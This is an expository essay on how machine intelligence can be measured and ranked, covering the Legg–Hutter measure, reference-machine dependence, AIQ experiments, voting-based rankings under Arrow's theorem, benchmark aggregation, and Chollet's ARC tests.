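Bruce Edmonds argued that the no free lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems don't apply, because the measure doesn't give all environments equal weight. This is correct, and the sample agents get different scores. But the disagreement then becomes about how to weight the environments, which the theorems don't determine.

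Legg and Hutter knew of no other theorem that limits how well computable agents can do on their measure. If one existed and humans scored above the limit, they wrote, that would prove that something in human thought is incomputable. Leike and Hutter's lookup tables rule out any such limit below AIXI's score, although the necessary tables would be far too large to build.

### How much the simplest environments count

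The weights fall so quickly that a small lead in a simple environment can outweigh total failure in more complex ones. Here are two agents in three environments:

| Environment | Length of description | Weight | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 bits | 0.00024 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.075 | 0.064 |

P ranks higher than Q, even though Q does almost as well in the first environment and perfectly in the other two, where P earns nothing. P outranks Q only if the first environment gets more than about 91 percent of the total weight, and here it gets 99 percent. With that weighting, P would still rank higher if its lead in the first environment were only 0.01.

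Hibbard points out that on any reference machine, a finite number of the measure's infinitely many environments determine all but a tiny part of every agent's score, because the weights have a finite sum. A less intelligent agent could therefore make a few lucky moves in the simplest environments and gain a lead that a better agent can never make up in the difficult ones.

Hibbard also objects to the reason for favoring short programs. In Solomonoff induction, programs are possible answers, and Occam's razor is a reason to prefer the simpler ones. But programs in the Legg–Hutter measure are questions, and longer programs are harder questions, so perhaps they should count more. If each environment in the table counted in proportion to the length of its program, Q would score 0.94 and P 0.07. Hibbard notes that reviewers discouraged him from including this objection.

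Legg and Hutter's partial answer is that complexity and difficulty are different. An extremely complex environment can still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They want to test whether agents expect simple explanations to be true, which requires weighting environments by complexity rather than difficulty.

Hibbard's proposal also can't work for all environments, since weights that kept growing with program length would have an infinite sum. But a test could give more weight to longer programs up to some limit, as exams give more points for harder questions. Such a test would be a worse estimate of how well an agent does when its environment is in fact more likely to be simple, but Legg and Hutter's answer doesn't show that it would be a worse test of intelligence.

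### Algorithmic IQ

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case. In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test, an early test based on similar ideas. Test-takers supply the missing letter in sequences such as a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _ (the answer is g), and each sequence is rated by a computable kind of complexity. People have taken the test, with sensible results, but it involves no interaction with an environment, so it can't measure how well an agent explores.

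In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) introduced the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), a test with interactive environments. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for randomness. Each program is an environment that reads the agent's actions and outputs an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. Short programs come up more often, so a plain average over the sample gives simple environments more weight.

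Some programs never finish, so Legg and Veness discard any that need more than 1,000 computing steps in a single cycle. About 90 percent of programs stay within the limit. They also run each program a second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero.

Legg and Veness tested six agents. The simplest were a random agent and Freq, which ignores its observations and usually picks the action with the best average reward. Three used versions of Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action leads to in each situation. The last was MC-AIXI, which approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures. Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs in each test. After 100,000 cycles per program, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected, from worst to best: random, Freq, the three versions of Q-learning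 from simplest to most advanced, and MC-AIXI. With fewer cycles, MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because it learns slowly, while the others stayed in the same order.

The simplest environments, those with very short programs, had a large influence on the scores in this sample but didn't completely determine them. Nearly 40 percent of the programs had at most 10 symbols, but a significant share had 20 or more. Legg and Veness found that programs with fewer than 5 symbols weren't very interesting as environments, and they couldn't understand many of those with 30.

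In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Vadinský (2016) repeated the experiment with newly generated programs and found the same order at the original settings. The scores of Freq and the Q-learning agents were within 1.4 points of the originals. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than before after 1,000 cycles and 4.3 points lower after 100,000, perhaps because Legg and Veness hadn't published the settings they used for it. MC-AIXI's scores varied widely with its settings. The 840 versions Vadinský tried averaged 47.5 after 100,000 cycles, but one group of 16 averaged 26.8 and another group of 192 averaged 51.9.

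The results of the two studies differ on the effect of small changes to the reference machine. Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols, and so the number of possible actions, from 2 to 20 and saw no important difference. Vadinský found that more actions lowered every agent's score except Freq's and changed the order of the agents. He thinks this may be partly because he had tuned the agents for five symbols. In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Vadinský concludes that the test seems reliable overall but depends on the reference machine and its settings.

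Later work applied the test to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn from rewards. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, compared two such methods with Q-learning. All reached similar maximum scores given enough training, but their scores differed widely after short training. The ranking therefore depends on how much training the agents get as well as on the environments.

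None of these experiments included people. Legg and Veness mention a different test, by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which humans did no better than simple Q-learning. Its environments had only three, six or nine states, with random connections between them. Legg and Veness suspect that this random structure suits algorithms better than humans. If so, the result mostly reflects the choice of environments and doesn't show that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person.

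### Machines that favor one environment

A far larger change to the reference machine can produce almost any ranking. Hibbard shows how to give half the weight to any environment, such as chess. He takes an ordinary machine and changes it as follows:

- The one-digit program "1" now runs chess.
- Programs that start with between 1 and *n* zeros, followed by a 1, never finish.
- After *n* + 1 zeros, the machine runs the rest of the program as the ordinary machine would.

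Chess now has a 1-bit description and a weight of 1/2. With *n* = 10, the other environments each need at least 11 extra bits, so together they get less than a thousandth of the weight. An agent's score is half its chess result plus a negligible amount, and Deep Blue outranks nearly everyone. The new machine is still universal, because it can run any program the ordinary machine can.

Legg and Hutter warned that changing the machine can change the order of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent ones. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the effect isn't always small, even for AIXI.

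### The indifference prior

The first of their constructions gives all agents the same score when only the first *m* steps count. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. On the new machine, every program starts with *m* extra digits, one for each step. The environment gets the agent's action unchanged where the digit is 0 and the opposite action where it is 1.

With *m* = 2, each old program has four new versions of equal weight, which begin with 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the old program rewarded pressing 1 in both rounds, each version rewards a different one of the four combinations of presses. An agent can learn from the first reward whether the machine reversed its first action, but not whether it will reverse the second. Whatever the agent does, its actions reach the old program as a series of fair coin tosses.

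All agents therefore have the same expected reward, as in the no free lunch theorems, although shorter programs still have more weight than longer ones. Leike and Hutter call this weighting the *indifference prior*. They accept that the machine is unnatural, since it has no programs of *m* bits or fewer. The machine also depends on *m*, and the agents' expected rewards may differ if their lifetime exceeds *m*.

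### The dogmatic prior

The second construction, the *dogmatic prior*, doesn't need a fixed lifetime. It makes AIXI imitate any computable agent, however foolish. Let π be the agent to imitate, and let ξ be the ordinary mixture of all environments with their simplicity weights. The construction goes like this:

1. Define a new environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
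2. Choose a small number ε and form the new mixture ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Every environment still has some weight, so this counts as a universal prior too.
3. Let AIXI use ξ′. As long as it acts like π, ν and ξ predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can shift its confidence from one to the other. The probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε).
4. Deviating from π is worthless if ν is true and earns at most 1 if ξ is true, so its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
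5. AIXI therefore does what π would do whenever it expects more than ε from continuing that way.

With ε = 0.01, AIXI is 99 percent sure that any deviation from π leads to hell, so it never tests this belief as long as the expected reward for following π stays above about 0.01. If π predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s but gets only every third digit right, AIXI does the same, although it could get half of them right by tossing a coin. Only an AIXI that maximizes just the next reward is immune, because hell affects only later rewards.

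Three results about the Legg–Hutter measure follow from constructions of this kind.

The first is that AIXI with this prior can score close to the minimum on the original measure. The worst possible agent minimizes its reward, and computable agents can come arbitrarily close to its score. Even such an agent gets some reward, because some environments give high rewards whatever it does. So with a small enough ε, AIXI will imitate it for long enough that later steps barely affect its score.

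One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. Let *a* be AIXI's first action, and suppose the measure puts 99.9 percent of its weight on an environment in which *a* leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, whatever it does later.

Finally, any computable agent can come close to the maximum score, even one that does nothing. If the measure uses a dogmatic prior for doing nothing, the best possible agent does nothing until the remaining rewards are negligible, so an agent that always does nothing scores almost as much. The dogmatic prior lowers the scores of other agents rather than making doing nothing more rewarding.

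### Every agent is Pareto optimal

Agents cannot be ranked by dominance either, though it would avoid the unreliable weights. One agent dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments, so every agent is Pareto optimal.

1. Y does better than X in some environment, so at some point the two must act differently after exactly the same history. Call this history *h*.
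2. Construct a new environment that starts by producing the observations and rewards in *h*, whatever the agent does. If the agent's next action is the one X would take, the reward is 1 forever. Otherwise it is 0 forever.
3. Both agents earn the same during *h*, but from then on X earns the maximum and Y earns nothing.
4. So X does better than Y in this environment, and Y doesn't dominate X after all.

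The new environment is computable even if X isn't, because a program only has to store one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddies" of X. For example, suppose X and Y both press left first and get a reward of 1, then X presses left again and Y presses right. Both agents' buddies give a reward of 1 after the first press. X's buddy then keeps giving rewards forever only if the second press is left, and Y's only if it is right.

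So without weights, no agent ranks above another. Any two agents either earn the same reward in every environment or are incomparable, and this includes AIXI and an agent that does nothing. Leaving out the complicated environments doesn't help much, because buddies need only a finite number of states and are therefore simple enough to remain under most restrictions.

Unlike the no free lunch theorems, the theorem doesn't average over anything. An agent's buddies may be very unlikely, and the theorem doesn't imply that the agent does well anywhere else. It only rules out a ranking of agents that holds in every computable environment.

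### Why prediction is different

Changing the reference machine matters much less for prediction. By the invariance theorem, it adds only a constant to the bound on Solomonoff induction's total loss.

One reason for the difference is that a predictor learns the outcome whether or not its prediction was right. A bad prior makes it lose heavily for a while, but the losses correct the prior. An agent sees only the results of its own actions. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of its own behavior correctly. A dogmatic AIXI that does nothing learns exactly how little reward this earns, but it never finds out how much it would have earned by acting.

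A predictor's total loss can grow without limit, so an added constant eventually stops mattering, but an agent's score can't exceed 1, and changing the machine multiplies the weights instead of adding a constant to the score. An interpreter of only 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of up to 1,024. In the example with P and Q, just swapping the lengths of the first two descriptions, so that the first environment takes 10 bits and the second takes 3, gives Q a score of about 0.126 and P about 0.0006.

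More exploration would help with the first problem. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent by Tor Lattimore that adds exploration to AIXI's method. Its average shortfall from the best possible reward goes to zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. AIXI doesn't have this property. That property could be the basis of a crude ranking that doesn't depend on the machine, with agents like BayesExp at the top.

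But the shortfall measures only how much an agent could still earn from its present position, so an agent can reduce it to zero by falling into a trap where no agent could earn anything. BayesExp also has to try actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Most people would consider this strange behavior for the most intelligent agents.

### Choosing a better machine

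The obvious reply to Leike and Hutter is that nobody would use such machines. Hibbard recommends an ordinary programming language with numbers and arithmetic, since numerical variables describe much of the physical world. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the machine's complexity. Legg and Veness find it somewhat reassuring that BF, the first and only language they tried, ranked the agents sensibly.

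This excludes Hibbard's chess machine and the scrambling machine, which people would devise only to make a point, but it doesn't single out one machine. Markus Müller tried to find the most natural machines by studying how easily universal machines can simulate each other. He hoped this would give a stable set of probabilities for the machines, but Leike and Hutter report that no such set exists.

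Requiring short interpreters isn't enough either. As Leike and Hutter point out, someone still has to choose the machine on which to measure the interpreters. The dogmatic machine also meets this requirement surprisingly well. With ε = 0.001, it can run any ordinary program with only 10 extra bits. In the other direction, the interpreter has to include a description of the agent to imitate, but that description is very short for an agent that does nothing. A limit that allows ordinary programming languages would probably allow this machine too.

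Another reply is to base the choice of reference machine on the available knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues do this for prediction with their information vantage point, which gives the machine everything the predictor could look up. For testing agents, Legg and Veness similarly imagine a complex reference machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge is as probable in the test as it is in reality. Ben Goertzel's *pragmatic general intelligence*, which Vadinský describes, goes further and lets the user supply the probabilities of environments and goals instead of deriving them from complexity.

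This seems the most promising approach for comparing real agents, because it turns the weights into claims about the world that could be wrong. For example, anyone who thinks that chess makes up half of the problems an agent will meet is mistaken. But such a machine would be very hard to build, which is why Legg and Veness started with a simple one. People who know different things would also get different rankings. The guarantee that Ebtekar and colleagues prove is about prediction, so it doesn't protect an agent that never tries the actions it is wrong about.

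The third reply is to give up the total ordering and rank one agent above another only if it scores higher on every machine in some set. The set can't contain all universal machines, because the ordering would then be as empty as dominance. For any two agents that ever act differently in a way that affects their rewards, some machine puts 99.9 percent of the weight on an environment where the first earns more, and another does the same for the second.

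One agent can stay ranked above another across a smaller set of reference machines. If each environment's complexity on these machines is within *c* bits of its complexity on a standard machine, its weight can rise or fall by a factor of at most 2^*c*. In the worst case, the weights fall by this factor wherever the first agent is ahead and rise by it wherever the second is ahead. The first agent is therefore sure to stay ahead only if its weighted leads on the standard machine add up to more than 2^(2*c*) times the second agent's.

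P's lead over Q in the first environment contributes 0.0125 to the difference in their scores, about 10 times the 0.00122 or so that Q's leads in the other two contribute. P is guaranteed to keep its higher rank if the machines differ by at most 1 bit, which requires a ratio of 4, but not if they differ by 2 bits, which requires a ratio of 16. Interpreters between real programming languages are far longer than 2 bits, so the guarantee is almost useless for them, although two real languages may give the environments that matter much more similar description lengths.

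In the AIQ tests, the learning agents all scored well above the random agent, whatever the number of symbols. But MC-AIXI's rank changed with the length of the test, and Vadinský found that it was especially sensitive to the number of actions. All the reference machines were versions of a single language, so even the comparison between learning and acting at random has been tested only narrowly.

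## Ranking agents by a vote among environments

A weighted average of rewards depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on the weights. Alexander avoids the problem of scale by counting only which of two agents earns more in each environment. The environments are then like voters and the agents like candidates. A lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001, since multiplying all the rewards in an environment by the same positive number wouldn't change what an agent has to do there. Elo ratings in chess also ignore the margin of victory.

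### Majorities can go in circles

The simplest way to count the votes is to rank one agent above another if it earns more in most environments. This can fail with only three agents and three environments:

| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

A earns more than B in environments 1 and 3, B earns more than C in 1 and 2, and C earns more than A in 2 and 3. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

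Ranking agents by their average reward can't produce a cycle, because each agent gets a single number. With equal weights on the environments, C comes first with 0.53, ahead of B with 0.50 and A with 0.47. But multiplying the rewards in environment 3 by ten puts A ahead of B without changing any votes.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't specific to majority voting. If a finite number of voters (at least two) rank three or more candidates, no method can always combine their rankings into a total ordering and also meet these four conditions:

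- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the method.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders those two, not on where the voters place anyone else.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences the result always follows.

Majority voting meets all four conditions but doesn't always produce an ordering. The Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for each rival it beats on each ballot, always produces an ordering but violates the third condition, independence. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tests and three AI models. The first two models tie with 10 points each, and the third has 7. A fourth model then joins without changing the order of the others on any test. It loses to the second model on all nine tests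 but beats the first on three of them, so the second model now leads the first by 19 points to 16.

Independence matters a great deal for ranking agents by intelligence, because building another AI shouldn't change whether an existing AI is more intelligent than a human. The condition that any combination of votes must be allowed is easier to give up, since real tests often agree. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to average scores, because they depend on how much better one agent does than another in each environment, while Arrow's voters only rank the agents.

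Alexander holds a separate election for each pair of agents. The three candidates are "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equally intelligent". The votes in these elections are linked, so Arrow's theorem may leave a loophole, but Alexander expects it to be hard to exploit.

### Decisive sets

Alexander replaces the majority with a list of *decisive* sets of environments. A ranks above B if the environments in which A earns more form a decisive set, and the two tie if the environments in which they earn the same do. The list has to be an *ultrafilter*, which means that it obeys four rules:

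1. The empty set isn't decisive.
2. A decisive set stays decisive when it gains more environments.
3. The environments that two decisive sets have in common also form a decisive set.
4. For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others is decisive.

Majorities among three environments satisfy every rule except rule 3. Environments 1 and 2 form a majority, and so do environments 1 and 3, but the two majorities share only environment 1, which is not a majority by itself. This failure of rule 3 makes the cycle possible.

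A ranking based on an ultrafilter has no cycles. Suppose A ranks above B and B ranks above C. By rule 3, the environments in which A earns more than B and B earns more than C form a decisive set. A earns more than C in all of them, so by rule 2 A ranks above C. Any two agents can also be compared. If neither the environments that favor A nor those that favor B are decisive, then by rules 3 and 4 the environments in which A and B earn the same are decisive, and the agents tie.

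The result is a total ordering, but with finitely many environments one of them always decides everything. For three environments the proof is short:

1. By rule 4, either environment 1 is decisive alone or 2 and 3 are decisive together.
2. In the latter case, either environment 2 is decisive alone or 1 and 3 are decisive together.
3. If both of these pairs are decisive, rule 3 makes environment 3, which they have in common, decisive alone.

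With more environments, the same process of elimination takes longer but always ends at one.

Such a dictator would be a poor test of intelligence. By Alexander's lemma about replayed moves, any deterministic environment gives a learner the same rank as an agent that only replays the learner's recorded moves.

The lemma depends on leaving out randomness. An environment could begin by picking another environment at random, using the Legg–Hutter weights as probabilities, and then behave like the one it picked. An agent's expected reward there would equal its Legg–Hutter score, and no recording could do well in every environment that might be picked.

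### Infinitely many environments

With infinitely many environments, the process of elimination can go on forever. Alexander uses Kirman and Sondermann's 1972 result that, for infinitely many voters, every method that respects unanimity and independence corresponds to an ultrafilter and has a dictator only if some voter is decisive alone. An ultrafilter with no such voter is called *free*.

Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can give an explicit example of one. If the environments are numbered, either the even-numbered ones or the odd-numbered ones must be decisive, and either choice is acceptable. The same question arises for the multiples of three, the primes and every other set, and all the answers have to fit together under rule 3. Alexander thinks the lack of an explicit example partly vindicates scholars who say that nobody can define intelligence.

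A more serious problem is that, with a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments affects the ranking. No single environment is decisive, so by rule 4 the set of all the others is, and by rule 3 that set remains decisive after removing any finite number of environments. Alexander criticizes the Legg–Hutter measure because environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determine it, although nearly all environments are more complex. His own comparison goes to the opposite extreme, because there are only finitely many of these simpler environments and so they have no effect on the ranking. Any set of tests that people could finish running is also finite, so it has no effect either.

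Different free ultrafilters also give different rankings. Any infinite set of environments is decisive under some free ultrafilter. Leike and Hutter showed that if two agents, A and B, ever act differently in the same situation, some environment rewards only A's choice and another rewards only B's. Dividing those rewards by 2, 3, 4 and so on produces infinitely many environments of each kind. So if the voters include all computable environments, one free ultrafilter ranks A above B and another ranks B above A. Alexander accepts that the order depends on this choice, and suggests that different choices might measure different types of intelligence. But voting then just replaces the choice of weights with the choice of a free ultrafilter, which nobody can write down.

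### Teams and quitters

Ultrafilters let Alexander prove theorems about how agents' ranks are related. One theorem concerns a team of two agents that acts like its first member if the first observation is an even number and like its second member if it is odd. If A ranks above A′ and B ranks above B′, then the team of A and B ranks above the team of A′ and B′.

This sounds obvious, but averages don't guarantee it. Here half the weight is on environments that start with an even number and half on those that start with an odd one:

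| Agent | Even start | Odd start | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| A′ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B′ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Team of A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Team of A′ and B′ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The better agents make the worse team because each gets the job it is bad at. The average seems to give the right answer here, and the theorem looks more like a weakness of ultrafilters than a strength. The theorem holds because either the even or the odd environments are decisive, and the others don't count. For the same reason, another of Alexander's theorems implies that such a team always ties with one of its members, so even a team of two specialists who divide the work perfectly ranks no higher than the better of them alone. Alexander calls the comparison a "rather monolithic approximation" of real intelligence.

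Another theorem is about agents that stop playing once they have earned a certain total. If skipping a turn earns nothing and rewards are never negative, stopping early can't increase an agent's total, so an agent with this rule never ranks above the same agent without it. This no longer holds if rewards can be negative, because stopping can avoid a later loss. Alexander concludes that which agent is more intelligent should then depend on how much risk people want to take.

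He doesn't recommend any of this for comparing people. His agents are fixed rules that carry nothing over from one environment to the next, whereas a chess player improves from game to game.

### Votes among AI benchmarks

People who rank AI models on a finite number of tests also have to choose between averaging the scores and combining the ranks, which treats each test as a voter. Averaging is the usual method. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposed voting rules as an alternative.

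Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its Intelligence Index, a prominent average of test scores, in September 2026. The company added two tests, dropped one that had become too easy, and doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40 percent. Of the two new tests, Claude Fable 5.1 led on AA-Briefcase, which simulates long office projects, while GPT-6 Astra led on GDP.pdf, which tests reading of long documents, by 33.2 percent to 26.2. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the whole index, but an average of just these two tests could put either model ahead, depending on the weights.

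When ranks are combined, adding one agent can reverse the order of two others, as Arrow's theorem predicts. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Arrow*, using older models and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. On high school world history, they ranked 15 models by their average position on accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude 3 Opus came third, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind both. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank by one and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Adding a model reversed the order of others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

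Majority voting avoids such reversals but can produce cycles. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Gordienko and colleagues searched many combinations of three measures and found cycles in 51 subjects. Some of these votes have little to do with intelligence. For example, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on brevity because its answers averaged 1.00 bytes instead of 1.17. Cycles almost never appeared when all three measures were versions of accuracy, but those versions differed only in how strictly a model's answer had to match the correct one.

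The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that cycles are also impossible if the number of voters is odd and the candidates can be arranged along a line so that each voter has a favorite and likes the others less the farther they are from it on either side. For three agents, this condition means that one of them never comes last, whereas in the cycle at the start of this section each comes last once. With three measures, Gordienko and colleagues found that the condition held in 93 percent of cases with three models but only 23 percent with nine. Majorities can be consistent even when it doesn't hold, and among nine models they were consistent in 80 percent of all cases.

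The more the tests disagree, the less stable the ranking tends to be. Zhang and Hardt measured this on 18 benchmarks, seven that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. For the averages, they looked for the most damaging way to replace some of the correct answers with random ones. This narrows the gaps between models on a test but shouldn't change their order, so it works like reducing the test's weight. In the worst case, it could move one of 100 models by about 85 places on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tests disagree strongly, and one of 28 models by about 9 places on SuperGLUE, whose tests mostly agree. A benchmark made of one test copied many times would be perfectly stable, but that test would be a dictator, deciding the ranking alone.

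Voting and averaging give the same ranking if each voter is a single question that a model gets right or wrong. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that the Borda count ranks models by accuracy in this case, provided each model answers each question once. Majorities can't form a cycle either, because one model's lead in votes over another equals the difference in their numbers of correct answers. The two methods can give different rankings only when somebody groups questions into tests or scores them more finely than right or wrong.

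Ignoring margins causes another problem when scores are uncertain, because a lead due to luck counts as a full vote. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that on 12 of 14 benchmarks, the data aren't enough to distinguish the top model from at least one other.

Cheating is harder when a benchmark ranks models by the average share of rivals they beat, which is essentially the Borda count. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tests a developer would have to train a model on for it to rank first. On a benchmark with 24 tests and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tests with this method, 13 with average scores and 12 with majority voting. However, adding a weak model can change the results of the method that was hardest to rig.

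## Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns new skills

Averages and votes don't account for how an agent got its scores. A developer who trains a model on a benchmark's problems can raise the model's rank without making it better at anything else. Chollet therefore proposed ranking systems by how efficiently they acquire skills rather than by how skilled they are (*On the Measure of Intelligence*, 2019).

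Chollet thinks developers can give a system any amount of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or training it on enough data. A program could store good responses to millions of situations in a video game and, in a new situation, copy the response for the most similar one. It would play well and be useless for anything else. OpenAI Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play, but within days of its public release, weaker players found strategies that reliably beat it. Skill at chess is good evidence of a person's intelligence because people have to learn the game, but it is poor evidence of a program's intelligence if engineers worked out how to play for it.

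### The formula

Suppose a system always reaches the required level of skill. In simplified form, its intelligence is then the average, over all tasks in a chosen *scope*, of

V × G / (P + E).

V is the value of reaching the required skill on a task, which the person doing the ranking chooses. The other terms compare amounts of information with the length of the *solution*, the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

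- P, for *priors*, is the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- E, for *experience*, is the relevant new information in each training step, added up over all steps. Repeating something the system has learned adds nothing, but repeating something it failed to take in counts again, so E can exceed 1.
- G, for *generalization difficulty*, is the share of the solution still missing from the initial system combined with the shortest program that does perfectly in training. If that program also works on new cases, G is 0.

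If a system sometimes fails to reach the required skill, the full formula counts those attempts as zero.

For example, two learners might face a single task with V = 1 and a solution of 1,000 bits. Each starts with 200 of these bits, so P = 0.2. Twenty training examples contain 40 more bits each. The quick learner takes in every example the first time, so its experience is 800 bits and E = 0.8. The slow learner has to see every example three times, so E = 2.4. If G is 0.3 for both, the quick learner scores 0.3/1.0 = 0.30 and the slow one scores 0.3/2.6 ≈ 0.12, although they end up with the same program and the same skill.

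Engineers built 900 of the bits into a third system. It needs only 100 bits of experience, so P + E is 1, the same as for the quick learner. But G can't be more than 0.1, since the system lacked only 100 bits. If G is 0.05, the system scores 0.05. A system that starts with the whole solution, as Deep Blue does for chess, scores 0.

Because of G, Chollet also disagrees with those who equate intelligence with finding the simplest pattern. In his example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". The very short rule "true above zero" fits both. But the next point, −0.1, is labeled "true", so the rule fails, while a longer program that copies the label of the nearest known point succeeds. Chollet concludes that a system that always picks the simplest fit can do well only where G is 0. However, the short rule would have been right if the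 label at −0.1 had been "false", so which program handles new cases better depends on the tasks in the scope.

### General only within a scope

Chollet uses the no free lunch theorem to argue that a measure of intelligence must specify a scope, since nobody is more intelligent than anybody else across all possible problems. He adds that the problems in our universe are a special subset of these, and asks whether human intelligence would extend to that whole subset.

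Chollet thinks it wouldn't, and compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well probably also tend to swim and throw well, so a statistician would find a general factor of fitness. Human bodies can climb Mount Everest, which they didn't evolve to do. But they can't survive on Venus or in most of the universe, so they are general only "in a limited sense".

Human minds have similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They fit shapes together well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

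Chollet therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all agents. He recommends measuring AI on tasks that matter to humans, which he thinks is the only scope people can meaningfully assess at present. The theorem supports only part of this position, since Legg and Hutter's scale already gives some problems more weight than others. The case for limiting the measure to human tasks rests on the evidence about human limits and on what people care about.

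### What the ordering leaves undefined

Once someone fixes the scope, the values and the required skill levels, every system gets a number, so the ordering is total. In practice the ordering is partial, because Chollet sets conditions for a fair comparison. Both systems must be able to learn the same tasks to the same level, and they should have similar prior knowledge. If they meet these conditions, the one that needs less experience is more intelligent. Deep Blue and a human don't meet them for any scope wider than chess.

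The last condition is there because nobody knows how to count prior knowledge. P depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general, and Chollet concedes that fully quantifying priors would be impractical. He also wants to exclude innate learning strategies from the count, since he regards them as part of intelligence. But the formula counts anything in the initial system that helps describe the solution, including a learning strategy, and he admits that the line between strategies and knowledge is blurry.

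The values used to weight the tasks are also subjective. When each of two systems learns some tasks more efficiently than the other, these values decide which one ranks higher. The measure leaves out computing time and energy, although Chollet suggests adding them for some purposes.

### The ARC tests

Chollet designed his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to keep P and E similar for all test-takers so that they don't have to be calculated. Each task has about three pairs of colored grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to move a red shape until it touches a blue one. The test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. The tasks assume only *Core Knowledge*, basic ideas about objects, goals, numbers and geometry that some psychologists consider innate.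 Some tasks stay secret so that developers can't prepare for them.

According to Chollet, a typical person can solve most of the tasks without practice. AI systems did much worse. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, report that the best competition entry solved 21 percent in 2020 and 53.5 percent in 2024. OpenAI's model o3 then reached 87.5 percent, at an estimated cost of $346,000 for 100 tasks. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that o3 cost $27 a task in a cheaper mode, compared with about $5 for a person.

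The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles of the same kind, which untrained people can still solve. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top competition score of 24 percent, at $0.20 a task. A year later the winner scored 91.25 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, consists of games without instructions. Players have to learn what the controls do and what the goal is by playing. People could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30 percent, and in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100 percent, according to ARC Prize.

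| Version | People | Earlier AI score | GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Cost per task or game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Most tasks | 21% (2020) | 98.5% | Person: $5; o3: $27 to about $3,460 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solvable without training | 24% (2025 competition) | 95.8% | 2025 competition winner: $0.20 |
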